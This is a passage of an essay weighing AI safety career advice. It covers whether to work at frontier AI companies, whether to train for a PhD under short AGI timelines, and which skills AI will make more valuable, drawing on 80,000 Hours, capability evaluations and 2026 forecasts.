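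If the institute offers her a job, she may have to take a pay cut. 80,000 Hours' advisers sometimes call such a move an "impact sabbatical", a few years at a lower salary before returning to the private sector. After a year or two she will have the context she lacked and can look for a job with more responsibility.

If nobody hires her, she needs to find out why before following Todd's fallback. The reason may be that she has managed a stable charity but never a fast-growing organisation, in which case a start-up would be an excellent place to spend two years. Respondents to Barnes' survey recommended start-ups for this kind of experience. But if employers doubted her understanding of AI safety, two years at a start-up would improve her management skills without addressing that doubt. She would do better to keep her job, help run events in the field and keep talking to people who work in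 it. Many rejected candidates receive little or no feedback, so she may have to ask her contacts for a frank opinion.

Jess Whittlestone took a similar route more slowly. Todd told 80,000 Hours that as a philosophy student at Oxford, she was most drawn to the philosophy of mind but couldn't see how to have a large impact with it. She explored policy and nonprofits, worked on evidence-based policy at the Behavioural Insights Team, then moved into AI ethics and policy. She eventually led AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and *TIME* named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI. Todd uses her story to show that people can come to love work that didn't interest them at first.

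Her story also shows that policy experience gained elsewhere can transfer to AI. But Todd chose it because it ended well, so it can't show how often such a move succeeds, and the same is true of Schwarzenegger's. Todd calls it a "very old school example", so she may also have faced less competition than people entering now. Readers can't tell from her story how much her skills mattered compared with good timing or an Oxford degree, and they can learn little from it about what anyone could achieve in three months.

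### Building skills inside AI companies

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, are among the best places to learn about the technology. They are also building the systems that many people in AI safety fear. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) gives the recommendation "it's complicated". Koehler (2024) presented the revision on the EA Forum and said that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about these jobs.

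At AI companies, 80,000 Hours favours roles that directly reduce risk, such as alignment research, information security and the design of safety policies. People in these roles may have better models, more computing power and closer contact with decision-makers than they could get outside the companies. But 80,000 Hours believes that the vast majority of jobs there, including those in marketing and product design, mainly speed up the development of dangerous systems. It generally advises against such jobs, though it allows for exceptions.

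80,000 Hours rejects the argument that taking a harmful job is acceptable because someone else would do it anyway. If a company picks you over the next candidate, you will probably do the work better, which does more damage if the work is harmful. The same reasoning gives a good safety researcher a reason to stay in the job, since a replacement would probably be less effective.

Building skills by working at these companies also carries risks. Colleagues can gradually change a person's views, and high pay can make it hard to leave. Governments and independent evaluators may distrust a former employee who still owns shares. Until a public outcry in May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

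The argument intensified in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this time key staff who stayed publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) explained Benton's move to METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI. He thinks competition leads every frontier company to invest too little in safety, and that outsiders can't restrain companies without seeing what they are doing. Many safety researchers he knows want to do the right thing but fear that less conscientious people would replace them if they left.

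On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, published an open letter titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". Bengio (2026) argued that the companies' safety efforts weren't doing enough to slow a dangerous race. He said he had once believed what he needed to believe to continue work he loved, and he asked researchers to reflect honestly on whether they wanted to take part in work that might be bringing humanity close to catastrophe. He acknowledged that staying has advantages, above all access to information and resources. He was also recruiting for LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, so he has an interest in persuading researchers to leave, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

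80,000 Hours has continued to advise people inside AI companies, telling them in *What should you do next?* that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who pressed the company over its political activities and two former employees: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project.

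The disagreement is about whether safety work inside a company reduces risk enough to outweigh helping the company move faster, and whether people could do the same work elsewhere. Building safety measures into a company's products requires working there, and somebody who does that well has a reasonable case for staying. Evaluators and policy researchers have more alternatives, as Benton's move shows, although he took with him what he had learned at Anthropic. The case is weakest for someone who would take a product or marketing job at one of these companies just to build skills, because they would be speeding up AI development from the start and could get most of the same career capital at another fast-growing firm.

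## Whether to build skills when AI may soon do the work

People who follow Todd's fallback and spend two years learning a skill are betting that they will still have time to use it and that AI won't be doing the work by then. Either bet can fail without the other. Someone training as a translator may have decades left to work but find that AI does most of the translating. Someone who wants to run a government department has probably chosen work that people will keep for themselves, but may need fifteen years to get the job.

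### Is there time to train?

When 80,000 Hours launched its skills series in February 2024, it wrote that career capital matters even to people working on urgent problems. As an example, it said that whether to do a PhD in machine learning (ML), the field behind modern AI, "doesn't depend (much) on your AI timelines", meaning your estimates of when AI will reach a given level. 80,000 Hours gave no argument for this in the announcement, but Alex Lawsen, one of its advisers, had published one a year earlier in a personal capacity.

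Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, started from a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gave a median date for AGI of July 2027. Forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, about six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived by the site's definition. Excluding that 9%, a six-year delay would preserve 41/91, or 45%, of the value of a career, even if all work after AGI were useless. On those figures, a PhD is worth the delay if it makes someone a little over twice as effective. Lawsen thought that fit could easily make a bigger difference than timelines, and that PhD students often do useful research anyway.

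Todd objected in the comments that this treats a year of work as equally valuable whenever it happens. If the AI safety community keeps growing, each extra person matters less over time, and he estimated that a year of work at the time might be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one a decade later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve much less than 10 people working for ten. Even if short, medium and long timelines were equally likely, he thought the best split of effort between them might be about 70%, 15% and 15%.

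Lawsen replied that he had also left out considerations on the other side. People working just before AGI will have a better idea of what it looks like, and experienced research leads become more useful as juniors join the field. A PhD also removes the most junior years of a career, which is a smaller loss than postponing the whole career. Todd agreed that some work could become more valuable as AGI gets closer.

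The claim about PhDs was reasonable for someone whose median estimate for AGI had moved from 25 years away to 20, which Todd also thought would make little difference. It is much weaker for someone who expects AGI within a few years. By Lawsen's method, a person who thinks there is only a 20% chance that their work will still matter in six years needs the PhD to multiply their impact by five.

Todd's own advice became more cautious. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, Todd (2025) warned readers about starting long training periods such as PhDs and medicine, but he had no objection to training for one or two years. He still saw a case for graduate study if someone could do useful work during it, expected slower AI progress or lacked other options. The forum post *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* adds that students may wait years to find out whether a project worked,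 which makes a PhD a slow way to learn even without short timelines.

### Which future to plan for

In his May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described three scenarios:

- AI companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, leading to AGI by about 2028 to 2030.
- Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s.
- Current methods run out, more computing power becomes too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades.

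One view is that people should act as if the fast scenario were true, because the world would be least prepared for it and extra work would matter most. Todd countered that a new college student might not have graduated by 2029, and that someone who has spent ten years rising through government may be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a fresh graduate. He therefore thought younger people should generally aim at the medium scenario, while established people, who have less career capital left to gain, could concentrate on the fast one.

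Todd also said that a person's ability to help rises over time, while leverage, the difference a given amount of work makes, falls. He put the best year to aim for at the point where the two curves cross.

Impact is ability multiplied by leverage, so it peaks when ability's percentage growth equals leverage's percentage decline, which isn't necessarily where the two curves cross. Suppose a student's ability grows by 50% in the first year, 30% in the second and 15% in the third, while leverage falls by 20% a year. Her potential impact rises by 20% in the first year and 4% in the second, then falls by 8% in the third, so she would be most useful after two years. The crossing point depends on the units. If both curves start at 1, they meet immediately, but if leverage starts at 10, they still haven't met after three years. Todd's mistake in using the crossing point doesn't affect his broader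 advice.

Finding the best single year also ignores the work someone gives up while training. In the following invented example, acting now produces 1 unit of good a year, while training produces nothing for two years and then 3 units a year, until AI makes the person's work irrelevant.

| Years left | Probability | Output from acting now | Output from training first | Value of each unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
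| 2 | 30% | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 40% | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| 20 | 30% | 20 | 54 | 0.5 |

If every unit counts equally, the expected output is 9 from acting now and 21 from training. The weights in the last column make early work much more valuable when time is short, but training still has the higher total, at 17.7 against 13.8. Acting now comes out ahead if a unit in the two-year case is worth more than 16.5. With the last column's weights unchanged, acting now also comes out ahead if the probability of the two-year case rises above about 41% and the probabilities of the other two cases stay in the same proportion.

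The result is sensitive to how much someone produces during and after training. For an established professional whose output would rise only to 1.5 units a year, training scores about 8.9 and acting now is clearly better. But if the trainee in the original example can produce half a unit a year while learning, a unit in the two-year case would have to be worth about 36 for acting now to be better. A job that lets someone contribute a little while learning is therefore a much safer choice than a course.

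### Preparing for a crisis

Expertise may also matter less in an emergency than this example assumes. Linch, the commenter who reported that many longtermists regretted their doctorates, raised this with Karnofsky in a 2021 comment on his post about aptitudes. He pointed to amateurs who had made better short-term pandemic forecasts than established experts, and to a software writer's work on finding vaccines for Californians. He expected generally competent people who would drop everything and do whatever was needed to be valuable in an AI crisis. On this view, the best preparation might be to practise on smaller emergencies instead of advancing steadily in a competitive field.

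Karnofsky agreed that people with little experience can do well working on new and neglected problems. But he expected many of the best opportunities to go to people who were already senior in AI labs or government, could run large projects, had an audience, or had worked with large models for years. He thought people needed to avoid becoming too attached to their jobs, but didn't need to practise dropping everything.

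His view looks right for those who started early. Todd told 80,000 Hours that people who moved into AI around 2015 or 2016 are now often senior in important nonprofits, safety teams and governments. But someone starting in late 2026 can't gain ten years of seniority by 2029. If the fast scenario is true, they will have to be useful in the way Linch described. They can still join a small organisation where a capable newcomer gets responsibility quickly, which Karnofsky also thought could be an excellent move.

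### Which skills gain value

Todd's June 2025 article is mainly about whether a skill will keep its value. Todd gave four marks of a skill likely to become more valuable as AI improves:

1. It is hard for AI. There may be little training data, the work may be messy and slow to show results, or people may want a human to be responsible.
2. Organisations need it to deploy AI. Examples include directing AI systems, checking their output and building data centres.
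3. People want far more of what it produces. Cheaper taxis led people to take more rides, but someone with a cheaper accountant still files one tax return a year.
4. It is hard for others to learn, which stops newcomers from quickly driving down its price.

Todd looked for skills with at least two of these traits. A tailor making bespoke suits in Naples has a skill that AI can't easily replicate, but nobody needs it to run AI systems, so he expected its value to rise only as fast as incomes.

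His main historical example was the bank teller. As cash machines spread in the 1990s, the number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to 13. That made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened many more. Total teller employment kept rising until 2008, with tellers spending less time counting money and more time talking to customers. Then online banking let customers avoid branches, and employment fell. Partial automation had made the rest of the job more valuable until a later technology replaced much of that too.

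The four marks are about wages, which are a poor guide to social impact. One of Todd's examples of a skill with good prospects, for example, was running bespoke tea tastings in San Francisco. In the May 2026 interview, Todd said that helping the transition to AGI go well is what matters from a social perspective. For someone trying to reduce the risks from AI, a skill that is in great demand for five years and then becomes worthless could therefore be an excellent choice.

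Todd was unsure about the future of coding, applied maths and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), as well as routine office work. 80,000 Hours had told people to learn to code about ten years earlier, just before demand for data scientists rose sharply, according to *How not to lose your job to AI*, the same article under its other title. Todd now thought that spending a month or two learning to code might have become more worthwhile, because AI speeds up the learning and knowing some code complements other skills. He was less confident about spending years on it.

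His article cuts across the 2024 list of skills:

| Skill on the 2024 list | What Todd expected to gain value | What he doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and politics | Knowing how to get decisions made | Routine briefings and administration |
| Organisation-building | Management, strategy, entrepreneurship | Routine administration |
| Research | Choosing directions, new conceptual insights | Applying established knowledge |
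| Communicating ideas | Judgement and a trusting audience | Routine writing |
| Software and tech | Directing and checking AI systems | Writing code as a long-term speciality |
| Emerging powers | Expertise in US–China relations | Translation |
| Engineering | AI hardware, robotics, power generation | Applying standard methods |
| Specialist expertise | Reaching the forefront and staying there | Recalling known facts |

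AI threatens to take over part of almost every skill on the list while making another part more valuable. But people have usually learned the more valuable part by doing the work that AI now threatens. A junior civil servant, for example, writes routine briefings before anyone asks for her judgement. Todd recognised this problem and suggested working at small, growing organisations or starting side projects, where people can practise management early. That may work for an ambitious graduate, but a side project won't teach anyone how a ministry works.

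### What had changed by late 2026

In June 2025, Todd wrote that AI could do software tasks of roughly one hour. METR measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

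A model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work. In July 2026, on the Super Data Science Podcast episode *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era*, Todd pointed out that time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete, were only about three hours at an 80% success rate. Even so, his doubts about coding now look too mild for anyone planning to train in it for several years.

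Todd had also called research taste one of the hardest things to automate. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of it in *TasteVal* by giving models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the score of the best human attempt with less than half the computing power (a 2.3-fold advantage, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025, although final scores had not accelerated in the same way.

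The test didn't cover choosing which problem to work on, where people still seem to be ahead. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to judge 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for guessing. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

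Todd's explanation has held up better than his examples. He argued that AI would improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then train models by trial and error. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. But until recently, designing experiments also seemed to be a matter of judgement, so choosing research problems may not stay beyond AI for the length of a PhD.

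### Forecasts that keep moving

The AI Futures Project is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had been only about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

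Three months later, their forecasts had changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the example above, anyone who gives the two-year case a 50% probability should act now.

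Their main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and METR said much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check the estimate properly. The estimate is a good reason to take the fast scenario seriously, but a weak basis for a career plan that only works if AGI arrives in 2027.

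In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the speed of AI's effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, people who can reform institutions will have more time to be useful, and more to do, than a forecast of AI capabilities alone would suggest.

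### Which advice still holds

80,000 Hours' strongest recommendation is to learn by doing work that already helps. That makes fellowships, jobs at small organisations and Todd's three-month route into the field better options than several years of preparation. A one- or two-year job elsewhere is still reasonable for someone who can't enter the field directly, especially if they are young and would learn much faster there.

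Organisation-building, policy and communication score well on the four marks, provided that people get beyond the routine parts. But the evidence for them is weaker than it looks, because METR's coding tasks and *TasteVal* don't measure whether AI could run a research institute or get a bill through a legislature. The case for these skills therefore rests largely on the difficulty of training AI for such work and on people wanting humans in charge.

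Software skills remain useful to people who already have them. Todd told 80,000 Hours that engineers were becoming busier because AI agents produced more code than the engineers could review. In July, he told the Super Data Science Podcast that ML engineers might never need to leave their career track, because AI might automate most other work soon after it automated theirs. But beginners should learn enough to direct AI tools and spot their mistakes before committing to more training. 80,000 Hours kept software on its list of skills when it removed engineering, but its case for software now depends more on the need to oversee AI tools.

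Todd advised technical workers to keep moving to whatever AI can't yet do, since "there isn't really solid ground". A student a year into a doctorate may find it hard to move, but Lawsen noted that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one. Starting an ML PhD now makes most sense for someone who can do useful safety research from the first year and is willing to leave when a better opportunity appears.
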